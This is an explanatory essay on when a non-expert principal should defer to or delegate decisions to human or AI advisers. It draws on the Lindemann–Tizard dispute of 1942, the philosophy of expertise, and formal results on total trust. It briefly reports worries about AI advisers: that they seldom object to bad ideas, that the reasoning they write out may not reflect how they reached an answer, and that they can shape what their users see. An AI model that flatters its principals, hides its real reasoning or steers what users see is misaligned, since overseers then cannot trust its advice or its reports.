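# Deferring to AI Advisers When a Non-Expert Decision-Maker Cannot Evaluate Their Advice

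## The problem of choosing between experts one cannot check

Deferring to an expert means adopting a specialist's judgement because it is the specialist's, without checking the grounds for it. Patients defer to doctors, and heads of government defer to scientists and economists on questions they could not work out alone. Philosophers study when this is reasonable as part of the epistemology of testimony, the theory of what people may believe on someone else's word. Economists model it as a game between a decision-maker and a better-informed party. The subject now matters to AI safety too, because people have begun to consult AI systems whose work they cannot check. Here the *principal* is the person who must decide and is responsible for the result, and an *adviser* is a human expert or AI system that recommends an action or an answer to the principal. The problem is hardest when two apparently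 qualified advisers contradict each other.

### Churchill, Lindemann and Tizard

Winston Churchill was in that position in the spring of 1942. On 30 March, Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and Churchill's friend since 1921, who was by then Lord Cherwell, sent him a paper on what the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command could do to Germany. By then, critics in Parliament and the other services wanted Bomber Command's resources used elsewhere. A study of aerial photographs, which Lindemann had started the year before, had found that fewer than a third of sorties came within five miles of their target.

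Lindemann's argument was simple arithmetic, and a prime minister could follow every step. He wrote that raids on Hull, Birmingham and other British towns had shown that one ton of bombs on a built-up area makes 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber flies about fourteen operations in its service life and carries about three tons each time, so it delivers about forty tons. British factories would build about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and together these would deliver 400,000 tons. If only half of that fell on built-up areas, it would make 20 to 40 million people homeless, and the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants held only 22 million. Lindemann concluded that bombing could drive most of those people, about a third of all Germans, out of their homes, and that this would break the country's spirit.

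Sir Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's scientific adviser, who had pushed through Britain's chain of radar stations before the war, disputed the inputs to Lindemann's estimate. He expected 7,000 bombers rather than 10,000, and thought it unlikely that more than a quarter of the bombs would land on target. Those two corrections reduce the useful tonnage from 200,000 to 70,000. New navigational aids would not be ready before 1943, and Tizard told Lindemann in *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* (1942) that the policy could not be decisive before the middle of that year. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who ran the Navy's operational research (the use of mathematics to plan military operations), also thought the estimate several times too high. Lindemann replied that he had done the calculation for the Prime Minister's benefit, not as statistical analysis, and that the effects would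 be catastrophic even if the numbers fell short.

The people around Churchill were not much help. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the Air Secretary, told him in *Minute, Sir Archibald Sinclair to Winston Churchill, 6/4/42* (1942) that the calculations were "simple, clear and convincing", though he attached conditions about bomber production. Sinclair's own ministry stood to gain from the paper. J. W. Baker, in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42* (1942), found little difference between Lindemann's figure for the tonnage needed to do decisive damage and one by the air commander Arthur Tedder. This apparently independent confirmation did not address Tizard's main objection, which was about how much would arrive on target. On 8 April, the researchers who had supplied Lindemann with his data on Hull and Birmingham published their own survey. They had found anxiety, but no mass anti-social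 behaviour and no measurable effect on the health of either town. The Cabinet asked John Singleton, a High Court judge and another layman, to look into the competing views. The offensive went ahead after Singleton reported in May that he doubted Germany could stand 12 or 18 months of intensified bombing, provided Russia held on land.

The quarrel became famous because C. P. Snow, a novelist and wartime scientific civil servant, made it the centre of a series of lectures at Harvard. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960) quotes him calling it the "climactic row" between the two men. In the version quoted at length in Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* (1994), Tizard found the estimate five times too high, Blackett independently found it six times too high, and a survey after the war put the figure at ten. Tizard gained a reputation as a defeatist. Snow's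 explanation was partly about power, since Lindemann sat in the Cabinet and Tizard did not, and partly about the attraction of a simple idea, since Lindemann offered a plan for winning the war while Tizard offered only objections to it.

Much of this is in dispute. Langworth's *Frederick Lindemann*, which is sympathetic to Churchill, argues the other side. The War Cabinet had approved the bombing of whole urban areas in February 1942, before Lindemann wrote his paper, so the paper reinforced an existing policy. On this account, the open question was how to divide new aircraft between Bomber Command and Coastal Command, which hunted German submarines. Tizard favoured the submarine war, and Blackett objected on principle to bombing civilians; both men disliked Lindemann. Churchill also heard from other scientists, and Langworth points out that Lindemann had brought several of his own critics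 to Churchill's attention. Snow also misremembered the paper as promising the destruction of half the houses in every town of more than 50,000 people. Snow and Blackett, who was a party to the quarrel, both shaped how later writers described it.

The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics* reports that Snow conceded Lindemann may have seen the importance of radar from the start, but still maintained that Lindemann nearly wrecked its development by putting his own devices first. Snow insisted that his main point, whatever Lindemann's competence, had always been that no government should again have a "scientific overlord", however wise.

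Langworth is right about the dates, which contradict the story that one bad calculation sent the bombers to Germany. But the dates don't show that the calculation was correct, and Langworth himself accepts that several scientists thought the damage estimate was 500 per cent too high. On the separate question of whether the offensive was worthwhile, The Washington Times (2013) quotes Tizard's post-war verdict that the damage did not justify the manpower and resources Britain used. Churchill had none of this hindsight in April 1942. He had calculations from two distinguished men and could not tell which of them had the better inputs.

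### What makes the problem hard

Three conditions make the choice difficult. The principal has no time to become an expert before the decision is due. The advisers contradict each other, so the principal cannot accept what both say. And either adviser may be wrong, through ignorance of the answer or because they have an interest in having the principal believe something else. Max Weber, whom Callander, Lambert and Matouschek quote, thought this was the normal condition of politics, with the political master a "dilettante" facing an expert official. Lindemann may have believed every figure in his paper, or he may have slanted them for a cause he believed in, and Churchill would have received the same paper either way.

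When experts are widely divided, suspending judgement may be good advice for laypeople who only need to decide what to believe. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* sets out Michael Huemer's argument for doing so, which is that if the experts can't resolve a question, other people probably can't either. But a prime minister who suspends judgement still has to allocate aircraft, and leaving them where they are is also a choice.

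Worsnip also distinguishes expertise about facts from expertise about what ought to be done with them, and the quarrel of 1942 blurred the two. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when specialists claim authority outside their field. Scientists were the right people to estimate how many people a ton of bombs would make homeless, but Churchill had no reason to defer to either side on whether to make them homeless.

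Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the starting point for most later work on the subject, traces the general problem to Plato's *Charmides*. There Socrates asks whether one person can test another's claim to knowledge, for instance whether anyone but a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Worsnip gives a modern version from Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen. To learn whether someone is reliable, a layperson has to check that person's past answers, which takes independent knowledge of the subject that the layperson lacks. The layperson can instead count as an expert anyone whom the relevant institutions recognise. This makes experts easy to find but doesn't guarantee that they deserve to be believed.

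John Hardwig argued in two papers, from 1985 and 1991, that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. He allowed that people can gain knowledge this way, and he did not mean that such reliance is wrong. But Goldman remarks that if trust really is blind, it is hard to see how it could be rationally justified. Other philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, reply that people are entitled to accept what they hear unless they have a stronger reason not to. This default may well hold in ordinary conversation, but it cannot settle a dispute between two experts, because it entitles the principal to believe each of them and the principal cannot believe both.

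Goldman replies to Hardwig by distinguishing an expert's reasons for a conclusion from a novice's reasons for thinking that the expert *has* good reasons, or better ones than a rival. The novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, because he is missing some of the premises, cannot judge whether they support the conclusion, or does not know what objections a specialist would raise. But he may still have reasons of the second kind. Suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut and no view of the road, while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing vehicles. If you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, you have a strong reason to doubt him, even if you know nothing about cars. Likewise, a juror who knows nothing about the crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

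Goldman calls the layperson's task the novice/two-expert problem. He separates it from the task of a scientist sizing up a colleague, who can begin from opinions of his own about the subject. Philip Kitcher calls that procedure "direct calibration", and the novice has nothing to calibrate with. Even so, Goldman lists five sources of evidence on which a novice might draw:

- The arguments that the rival experts give for their own views and against each other's.
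- The agreement of further experts with one side or the other.
- Appraisals of the rivals by people in a position to judge experts, including the appraisals that stand behind degrees and other credentials.
- Evidence of the rivals' interests and biases on the question at issue.
- The rivals' past record of being right or wrong.

Churchill had evidence of each of these kinds, but it did not all favour the same adviser. Blackett agreed with Tizard, but both men had other reasons to want the bombers elsewhere. Tizard had been right about radar, and Lindemann had been right to doubt the accuracy of the bombers he was now defending.

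How far the arguments and the record can help depends on a second distinction of Goldman's. A statement is *esoteric* if the novice cannot establish its truth from their own position, and *exoteric* if they can. Most of what an expert asserts within the field is esoteric, so listening to a technical argument often leaves a layperson no wiser. But an esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over a certain town a century from now, a layperson today cannot check the prediction, but anyone in the town on the day can check it by looking up. A novice can therefore sometimes build up a record of an expert's accuracy without learning the expert's methods. In April 1942 the claim that Britain would have 10,000 new bombers by mid-1943 was esoteric for Churchill, but once that date came, a clerk could check it by counting the bombers. The claim about the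 effect on German morale remained esoteric during the war.

### When the adviser is an AI system

Goldman was writing about people. An AI system changes what the principal can do to an adviser before trusting it. Churchill could not have put the same question to Lindemann fifty times, in slightly different words, with Lindemann forgetting each answer before he gave the next. He could not have set Lindemann a thousand problems with known answers over a weekend, or made a second Lindemann and told it to find the mistakes in the first one's paper. All of this is cheap with a language model. It makes the evidence of past performance, which is scarce and slow to gather for a human expert, something a government could produce on demand, at least for questions that have checkable answers. (The copies are a different matter. They may share the same mistakes, so fifty of them agreeing is not like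 fifty scientists agreeing.)

Asking an AI adviser the same question many times can also show how steady its answer is. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who note that chatbots can give different responses to identical questions. A decision-maker who asks only once, as most busy people do, gets one of several possible answers and may mistake it for the adviser's settled opinion.

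The principal also loses something by relying on an AI adviser. A human adviser has a career at stake, and fear for their reputation helps keep them careful. It can also keep them quiet. In Snow's account, Tizard's career suffered for his dissent. An AI system has no career to lose, so neither effect operates in the usual way, and any discipline has to come from the company that trains it and the people who choose whether to keep using it. Its reasoning may also be harder to inspect. Tizard could take apart Lindemann's estimate because Lindemann had written down the steps behind it, and anyone could replace 10,000 with 7,000 and see how the result changed. A language model will also write out steps, but they may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

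Some political leaders already use AI chatbots. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a business newspaper that he often used ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion, asking what others had done or whether the government should consider the exact opposite. According to Euronews, his spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the tools and that Kristersson used them only for general analysis and first assessments. Euronews also quoted Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who replied that relying on such systems for simple things breeds overconfidence in them, and that Swedes had not voted for government by ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2026 Donald Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One, "I use AI," but declined to say how, according to The Korea Times, so it is unclear whether he has ever consulted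 a chatbot about policy. Senator Tommy Tuberville closely fits Goldman's description of a novice when he asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives.

### The argument over Furman's claim

Under Barack Obama, Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, a body of about 35 people that briefs the president. In October 2026 he launched Econvitals, a site of economic data and analysis that he had built in his spare time, largely with Anthropic's Claude. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) quotes Furman as saying that if he ran the Council today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI. He said these systems are better than any human on facts if used properly, with other AI agents checking the output, but he thought them less creative than the best people.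 He also thought humans would still have to handle meetings, the press and Congress, though these had been the smaller part of the work.

Former colleagues objected for different reasons. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the Council under Joe Biden, said in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) that presidents want to know how a jobs report fits their agenda and the day's trip to Iowa, and that AI is poor at reading a room. Claudia Sahm, a former economist at the Federal Reserve and the Council, pointed to the work Furman's junior staff went on to do in later administrations and research institutes. Casey Mulligan, who served on the Council under Trump, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices then needed more economists, because faster research raised the demand for it.

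In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman regretted the provocative example but argued that it may have understated the case, because about ten people with AI could now do most of what his 35 people had done. He thought AI, directed by the senior economists he had worked for, could do 95 per cent of his first job at the Council, in the Clinton years. He considered the chair's job safe only because it consists mostly of briefing, testifying and persuading. He said he was not sure he was right, only that he was not obviously wrong.

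Sahm's longer reply in Mint's *AI advising the White House?* comes closest to the problem of deference. Sahm argues that the most important thing economic advisers do is stop bad ideas. The economist Kenneth Arrow used to say that nothing he had done in his life was worth more than one memo from his time on the CEA staff, which argued against using an atomic bomb to widen the Panama Canal. Sahm thinks an AI model will seldom object to a bad idea, whereas staff on loan from universities will, because they have less to lose than political appointees. Sahm would keep the AI as an extra round of checks. The claim about AI models is based on experience rather than measurement, so it is more a hypothesis worth testing than a finding.

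Furman's testimony is limited by the fact that he can check Claude's work, a point neither side emphasized. When Claude drafts a note on inflation, Furman knows whether it is any good, so his confidence in the system comes from something like Kitcher's direct calibration. The president who reads the note cannot judge it, and trusts the system because the chair does. A Council of ten people and an AI system still has someone who can tell good analysis from bad, so the worry about junior staff concerns more than their careers. If people learn to judge economic analysis by producing it, a government that stops hiring beginners may run short of people able to check the system.

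The other side of a policy dispute will have the same tools. On 18 November Furman typed one sentence into Paperwright, another of his systems, then taught a class and had lunch. Three hours later he had a 90-page paper on Britain's minimum wage. Scott Wallsten, who interviewed him for *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman* (2026), asked how anyone in Congress can decide which studies to believe when every side can produce competent-looking ones overnight. A thick report with proper tables used to take a trained economist months, so a layperson could infer from its existence that somebody qualified had thought the position worth the effort. That was never strong evidence, though a layperson could use it without knowing any economics, and it is now very weak.

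## When letting an adviser decide beats deciding for oneself

A president who cannot judge a 90-page paper on the minimum wage may still do better by *delegating*, which means letting an adviser who can judge it make the decision. In the simplest case, there is one adviser, human or AI, who wants exactly what the principal (here, the president) wants. Advisers with aims of their own are a separate problem. Whether the principal gains from delegating then depends on whether the adviser's opinions are better than the principal's, and in what sense.

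### Why the principal cannot simply copy the expert

Philosophers who work on this describe opinions as *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. The natural rule for deferring to an expert is to adopt the expert's credences as soon as you learn them. If the forecaster gives rain 0.7, so do you. Philosophers call this rule Reflection. To write it down, let π stand for the principal's credences, P for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of credences that the expert might have. Reflection is the requirement that, for every claim q,

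π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q),

where the bar means "on the supposition that".

The rule fails for experts who doubt their own expertise, whom *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls "modest". Suppose Churchill had resolved to adopt the credences of whichever scientist understood bombing best. Suppose too that this was Tizard, who was only 70 per cent sure of it because he thought Blackett might be the better judge. On the supposition that Tizard is the best judge, Churchill has to give that claim a credence of 1. But Reflection also requires him to adopt Tizard's credence in it, which is 0.7.

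In the general proof, let ρ be the credences of a modest expert, so that ρ(P = ρ) is less than 1. Substituting "P = ρ" for q in Reflection gives π(P = ρ | P = ρ) = ρ(P = ρ), which is less than 1. But by the laws of probability, every claim has probability 1 conditional on itself. So a principal who gives any chance to the expert being modest cannot obey Reflection. This is a problem because most advisers worth consulting have some doubt about themselves.

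One popular repair, New Reflection, is to adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning that they were the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is far too permissive. Suppose there are two possible worlds, a and b, and an "expert" who always gives a credence of only 0.2 to whichever is actual. If this expert learned that their credences were the expert's, they could infer which world was actual and would then get everything right. New Reflection therefore permits the principal to defer to them. Yet if the principal lets the expert choose between an even-money bet on a and one on b, the expert will pick the losing bet every time.

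### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start instead from decisions. To defer to an expert, on their account, is to prefer giving the expert power of attorney: you would rather have any decision made with the expert's credences, and your own goals, than make it with your own credences. They then looked for a condition on beliefs that matches this preference, and found one that they call *total trust*. On learning that the expert's estimate of any quantity is at least t, the principal's own estimate should be at least t. An estimate here is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, for every quantity X and every number t,

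E_π(X | E_P(X) ≥ t) ≥ t,

where E_π is the principal's estimate and E_P is the expert's. The same then holds with "at most" in place of "at least". Because the principal has to move to the expert's side of the line, and not to the expert's exact figure, modesty causes no contradiction. If Churchill learns that Tizard is at least 70 per cent sure of being the best judge, he is free to become more than 70 per cent sure himself.

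A small example from the same paper shows what the principal gains. The principal assigns a credence of 0.5 to each of two worlds, a and b. The expert's credence in a is 0.9 when a is actual and 0.2 when b is. Suppose a bet wins 1 in a and loses c in b. Deciding alone, the principal expects 0.5 − 0.5c and so accepts only if c is below 1. The expert accepts if c is below 9 when the expert's credence in a is 0.9, but only if c is below 0.25 when that credence is 0.2.

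| Loss in b (c) | Principal alone | Expert in a | Expert in b | Value of deciding alone | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | accepts | accepts | accepts | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | accepts | accepts | declines | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | declines | accepts | declines | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | declines | declines | declines | 0 | 0 |

The principal does better by delegating when c is between 0.25 and 9, because in that range the expert's choice depends on which world is actual. Outside that range, the expert makes the same choice in both worlds, and the principal would have made it too, so delegating makes no difference.

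Dorst and colleagues prove that, in general, a principal totally trusts an expert if and only if, for every possible decision, the principal expects to do at least as well by letting the expert choose as by choosing alone. One half of the proof runs as follows. If total trust fails, there is some quantity, say the value of a mine, that the principal would put at only 80 on learning that the expert puts it at 100 or more. Given a choice between the mine and a cash sum just under 100, the expert would take the mine whenever the expert's estimate is 100 or more, and in those cases the principal expects the mine to be worth only 80. The principal would do better to take the cash without asking. So whenever total trust fails, there is some decision the principal should make alone.

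Adopting an expert's opinions without totally trusting the expert is also risky. Someone could offer the principal two bets, one before the change of mind and one after. Each would look acceptable at the time, but together they would lose money in every possible world.

The condition has to cover every quantity, not just every true-or-false claim. Dorst had earlier proposed a weaker principle that covers only claims. It says that if the expert is at least 80 per cent confident of something, the principal should be too, and likewise for confidence on the supposition of something else. He conjectured that this was enough to justify delegation, but his co-authors found a counterexample by computer. The principal assigns probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27 to three worlds and satisfies the weaker principle on every question about them. A bet pays 29 in the first world, loses 3 in the second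 and loses 13 in the third. The expert would accept the bet whichever world was actual, but the principal expects to lose 0.26 on it. A principal can therefore be right to trust an adviser on every yes-or-no question and still be wrong to let that adviser decide how much to stake. Much of the testing of AI systems uses questions with a single right answer, so good results on those tests don't establish whether an AI adviser should be trusted with that decision.

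### What total trust has to do with accuracy

Total trust can also be defined in terms of accuracy rather than decisions. A principal totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when the principal expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as the principal's own on *every* reasonable way of scoring accuracy. A scoring method is reasonable if people always expect to score best by reporting their honest estimate, so nobody expects a better score from exaggerating. Molinari (2023) later gave a simpler proof, in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, by scoring all of a person's opinions together.

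An adviser with a better average accuracy score can still be the wrong one to put in charge of a decision where a rare mistake causes a large loss. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, to which the principal assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. If the third outcome is true, the expert agrees with the principal. If it is false, the expert knows this and gives the first outcome 0.9 and the second 0.1, whereas the principal, on learning the same thing, would give them 0.8 and 0.2. On whether the first outcome will happen, the principal expects a squared error of 0.24 from their own probability and only about 0.17 from the expert's. Now suppose a bet wins 1 on the first outcome, loses 5 on the second and pays nothing on the third. The expert is overconfident and accepts the bet whenever the third outcome is false, so the principal expects to lose 0.1 on average by letting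 the expert decide.

Self-doubt also has to take the right form. Roughly, each possible expert's credences must be a mixture of what that expert would think on learning that they were the expert and what the other possible experts think. The paper compares two sets of possible experts. Two of their nine credences differ by a sixteenth and the rest are identical, so nobody could tell the sets apart by judging whether the advisers seemed suitably humble. Yet a principal who thinks all three worlds equally likely totally trusts the first set, while no principal can totally trust the second.

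The theorem assumes a finite number of possible worlds. Weatherson (2026) argues in *Deference and Infinite Frames* that the theorem and two other recent results about deference do not, in general, carry over to infinite cases. This restriction probably matters little in practice, since a finance minister can round a growth forecast to the nearest tenth of a per cent.

Another of Weatherson's examples is more troubling for practice. A bet pays 3 in one world, pays 9 in a second and loses 6 in a third, and the three worlds are equally likely. A person with no information should accept the bet, with an expected gain of 2. Of two advisers, the first has a source of information that always narrows the possibilities at least as far as the second's. Yet the expected gain is 3 if the first adviser decides and 4 if the second does. In the first world, the first adviser's source leaves both the first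 and third worlds open, although in the third world it would have identified that world outright. An adviser who noticed this would work out that they were in the first world, but this adviser doesn't notice and turns down a winning bet. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1953 that better information never makes a person's decisions worse in expectation, but his proof applies to people who know exactly what evidence they have. If advisers can overlook what they could infer from their own silence or ignorance, letting the better-informed adviser decide may lead to worse results.

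All of these results concern what the principal *expects*. A principal who totally trusts a quack will expect to gain by delegating to the quack. The principal can learn from the theorem what to look for in an adviser, but needs other evidence that a particular adviser has it.

### Trusting an adviser on some questions only

Hardly anyone defers to one person about everything. People use the weather service's forecast to decide about an umbrella, and would ignore its views on share prices. *Local trust* is total trust limited to quantities that depend on a particular question. *Local Trust*, an online essay based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, illustrates it with a forecaster named Alice, who may be completely certain of her own expertise. The principal thinks rain 40 per cent likely and knows the following about her forecasts:

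| Alice's credence in rain | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 15 | always |
| 75% | 1 in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 in 5 | never |

If the principal learns only that Alice's credence in rain is 75 per cent or more, the principal's credence becomes exactly 75 per cent, so local trust holds. But if the principal learns that Alice's credence is *exactly* 75 per cent, the principal's credence should be 70 per cent. The principal therefore trusts Alice about rain but violates Reflection, and this does not depend on Alice's modesty.

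Suppose a bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 2.60 if it doesn't. A principal deciding alone would decline it and get nothing. Alice would accept it when her forecast is 75 or 100 per cent, so the principal can expect 0.04 from letting her choose. A principal who hears her forecast and corrects it would accept only when it is 100 per cent, and can expect about 0.07. *Local Trust* gives this ordering as a general one: it is best to use your own credence after hearing the expert's, next best to use the expert's, and worst to use the one you started with. The ordering also applies to the earlier two-world example, where an expert's credence of 0.9 occurs only in world a. A principal who hears that credence can therefore safely accept the bet even at c = 10, where delegating earns nothing.

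This seems to settle the matter in favour of taking advice and then deciding for oneself. But the principal in the example knows that Alice's 75 means 70. A principal who lacks that knowledge, and corrects her forecasts by guesswork, may easily end up below the 0.04 that delegation would have brought. (The theory is also less complete here. Dorst and colleagues proved the link with accuracy one quantity at a time, but for delegation on a single question they left half of the equivalence as a conjecture.)

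### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about how much principals should trust themselves to make such corrections. On the *preemption* view, an authority's judgement should replace the principal's own reasons rather than be added to them. Joseph Raz proposed this for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Zagzebski compares the principal to a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it, and who knows about being late but doesn't weigh that against the law. On the *total-evidence* view, an authority's judgement is strong evidence, which the principal should weigh together with all their other evidence. Christoph Jäger and Lackey hold versions of this view. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey compares the expert to a witness at a trial, who gives the jurors evidence without telling them what verdict to reach.

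Raz bases his argument for preemption on track records. If an adviser makes fewer mistakes than you do, following the adviser every time brings your error rate down to theirs. If you sometimes follow your own judgement instead, you keep your higher error rate on those occasions. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red the rest, and the subject has to predict the colour. Rats end up always choosing green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to predict green only three-quarters of the time, and unless they can tell which flashes will be red, they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time.

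If a novice is right on 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions, an adviser is right on 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 420 out of 1,000 questions. The adviser will be right on 360 of these and the novice on 60, so the adviser is right in about 86 per cent of disagreements. A novice who always follows the adviser gets 900 answers right, while one who overrules the adviser in a random tenth of their disagreements gets 870.

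Lackey replies that nobody has to pick at random, and that a novice who overrules the adviser only when certain that the adviser is wrong, or only when the advice is highly doubtful, would do better than one who always defers. But suppose the novice feels certain in half of the 60 disagreements where the novice is right, and in a tenth of the 360 where the adviser is right. Acting on that feeling would fix 30 of the adviser's mistakes and introduce 36 new ones, even though the feeling is five times as common when it is correct. Because the adviser is right in six times as many of these disagreements as the novice, the feeling would have to be more than six times as common when the novice is right for overruling to help. Lackey's policy of overruling only when one *knows* that the adviser is wrong would work, but it is hard to apply because people who merely feel certain usually think they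 know.

Bokros states a version of the track-record argument in terms of credences and expected accuracy. An authority on a claim is someone whose credence in it you expect to be more accurate than yours. If you could reliably pick out that person's mistakes, you would be more accurate on those claims, and the person would not be your authority on them. So Lackey's exceptions would be cases where the other person is not an authority, rather than cases where you should weigh your own view against an authority's. But Bokros's argument ends up closer to the total-evidence view, because your own credence keeps some weight unless you are certain that the adviser is the better judge, and you hardly ever are. Suppose your credence is 0.2, the adviser's is 0.9, and you are 95 per cent sure that the adviser is the better judge. Weighting each credence by the chance that its owner is the better judge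 gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 0.87.

The averaging formula is only safe if the adviser has already used all of the principal's evidence. Suppose a novice is right 60 per cent of the time, an adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The adviser's answer is then right about 93 per cent of the time when they agree and 86 per cent when they disagree, and no average of 0.6 and 0.9 can come to 0.93. This suggests that the dispute depends on whether the principal's opinion contains any information that the adviser has not used. If the novice has read the same reports as the adviser and thought about them less well, the novice's opinion adds nothing, and counting it would count the same reports twice. The right credence in the adviser's answer is then 0.9 whether or not the novice agrees, as preemptionists hold.

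Even then, the adviser's answer is still more likely to be right, and the novice's disagreement affects only how confident the novice should be in it. That change in confidence can still change what the novice ought to do. Suppose a project gains 1 if the adviser is right and loses 7 if not. At a credence of 0.9 the novice expects to gain 0.2, but at 0.86 the novice expects to lose 0.12. A minister may therefore be right to accept that an adviser's answer is probably correct and also right to let a private doubt prevent an irreversible commitment. In a related point against Raz, Lackey argues that if following the authority every time gives the best record, a novice can achieve that record by letting the authority's word outweigh all other reasons, without setting those reasons aside.

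The two camps agree more than they seem to about outrageous advice. In Zagzebski's example, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski thinks the patient may refuse, because the patient is surer that this is wrong than that the doctor is a reliable guide. Lackey objects that this is just weighing evidence, and that a patient who had set aside all other reasons could not notice that the advice was absurd. A preemptionist can answer that the rule is to defer to those you judge to be authorities, so the patient can also comply by no longer judging this doctor to be one. That is a fair answer, but it requires the patient to keep using some independent knowledge. How much protection this gives depends on the subject. Anyone can see that 4,000 pills is too many, but few patients would notice if the doctor wrote 40 milligrams for a drug that is safe at 4.

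### What would justify overruling the adviser

To justify overruling an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time, the principal needs evidence that the adviser has not already used and that favours the other answer by more than nine to one. The nine-to-one figure is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A hunch from a novice who is right 60 per cent of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

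Principals sometimes have evidence that strong. A prime minister may know that a trade agreement will be signed on Friday, while the adviser forecasting next year's exports does not. If Kristersson kept sensitive information out of his chatbots, they must have lacked some of the facts he had. A principal may also know something about the adviser, such as that their production estimates have been too high three years running. And the recommendation may rest on a judgement about what is worth having, on which the adviser has no special authority.

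But a principal who knows a fact the adviser lacks may still be bad at judging what follows from it. The trade agreement, for example, might reduce exports in the first year while firms wait for the new tariffs. It is usually better to give the adviser the missing fact and ask again, because the principal then benefits from both the fact and the adviser's skill. This takes seconds with an AI system, though it can take days with a human expert. The principal should keep the decision, rather than just correct the advice, mainly when they cannot share the fact or the adviser does not respond to it sensibly.

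### Deference to AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks which of the two views suits AI. He accepts that some AI systems could count as authorities, because they are reliably more accurate than their users in a given field. "AI Preemptionism" is his name for the view that the output of such a system should replace the user's own reasons. He rejects it on three grounds, each of them an old objection to preemption that he thinks is worse for AI:

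- Authorities can miss reasons that a layperson has. Users of a system with an impressive record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.
- Deference can trap people in a corrupt community. AI systems can shape what their users see, and they lack the hesitation and self-doubt by which people give away their mistakes.
- A person who drops their own reasons may end up with nothing in their place. A doctor who adopts an unexplained diagnosis has a conclusion and no grounds for it. (Whether the reasons that AI systems do offer are their real ones is a further problem.)

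Lange recommends replacing preemption with deference by default to a system of demonstrated reliability. Lange advises withholding or revisiting that deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority (human or AI) disagrees, or if the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

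Most of this is an argument against misplaced trust. Users who think a system is infallible, or that its output reflects facts it never received, have misjudged its authority, and a preemptionist would agree that they should not defer so completely. People whose information a system has corrupted are also mistaken about which sources are authorities, and weighing the evidence will not help them if the system also selected that evidence. Lange's first objection does count against preemption itself when a user has a relevant fact that a rightly trusted system lacks. Replacing the user's reasons with the system's output then discards information, however reliable the system is.

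His point about losing one's grounds also applies when the trust is well placed, but it does not show that the adviser's answer is less likely to be right. The loss matters later, when the minister has to defend the decision in parliament or meets a new case that the adviser has not covered. Lackey describes how people who finally reject an authority they have relied on for everything have to start again from nothing, because they have gathered no other evidence in the meantime. A government could be in that position overnight if it had to withdraw a faulty AI system.

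Lange says his account will keep human experts in practice, because they have to watch for his four conditions. This seems optimistic, since a doctor who accepts a diagnosis after checking that the system has been validated for that kind of scan is not practising diagnosis. The same difficulty arises with Furman's junior economists.

In practice, Lange's procedure is closer to preemption than his definition suggests. He defines an AI output as one contributing reason among others, but when none of the four conditions holds, the user simply defers. The 60 per cent novice's disagreement would then have no effect, though with independent errors it ought to lower confidence in the AI's answer from 0.9 to 0.86. The condition about independent reasons could also let users avoid deferring in almost any case, because a motivated user can nearly always think of some factor that the system's output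 might not reflect. Such a factor is a much better reason to ask the system again than to overrule it.

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) makes the more basic objection that high predictive accuracy does not make an AI system a genuine expert or oblige people to rely on it. That may be right about the meaning of expertise, but the decision to delegate depends on whether the principal can expect to do better by using the system's estimates. People defer to thermometers, which are not experts, and Dorst and colleagues count a person's own evidence and the objective chances among the things that deserve deference.

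Lange thinks that few current systems meet his standard, and that narrow medical-imaging tools backed by rigorous clinical trials come closest. The survey he cites on AI performance dates from 2024 and is badly out of date. But his standard requires sustained accuracy in a defined field, continuing checks and some way for users to notice failures, and a system can become far more capable without anyone adding those checks. To apply his conditions, a minister also needs information about advisers' records, including where someone has tested the system, what mistakes it keeps making and whether a rival adviser is comparably reliable.

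## Judging advisers by their record and credentials

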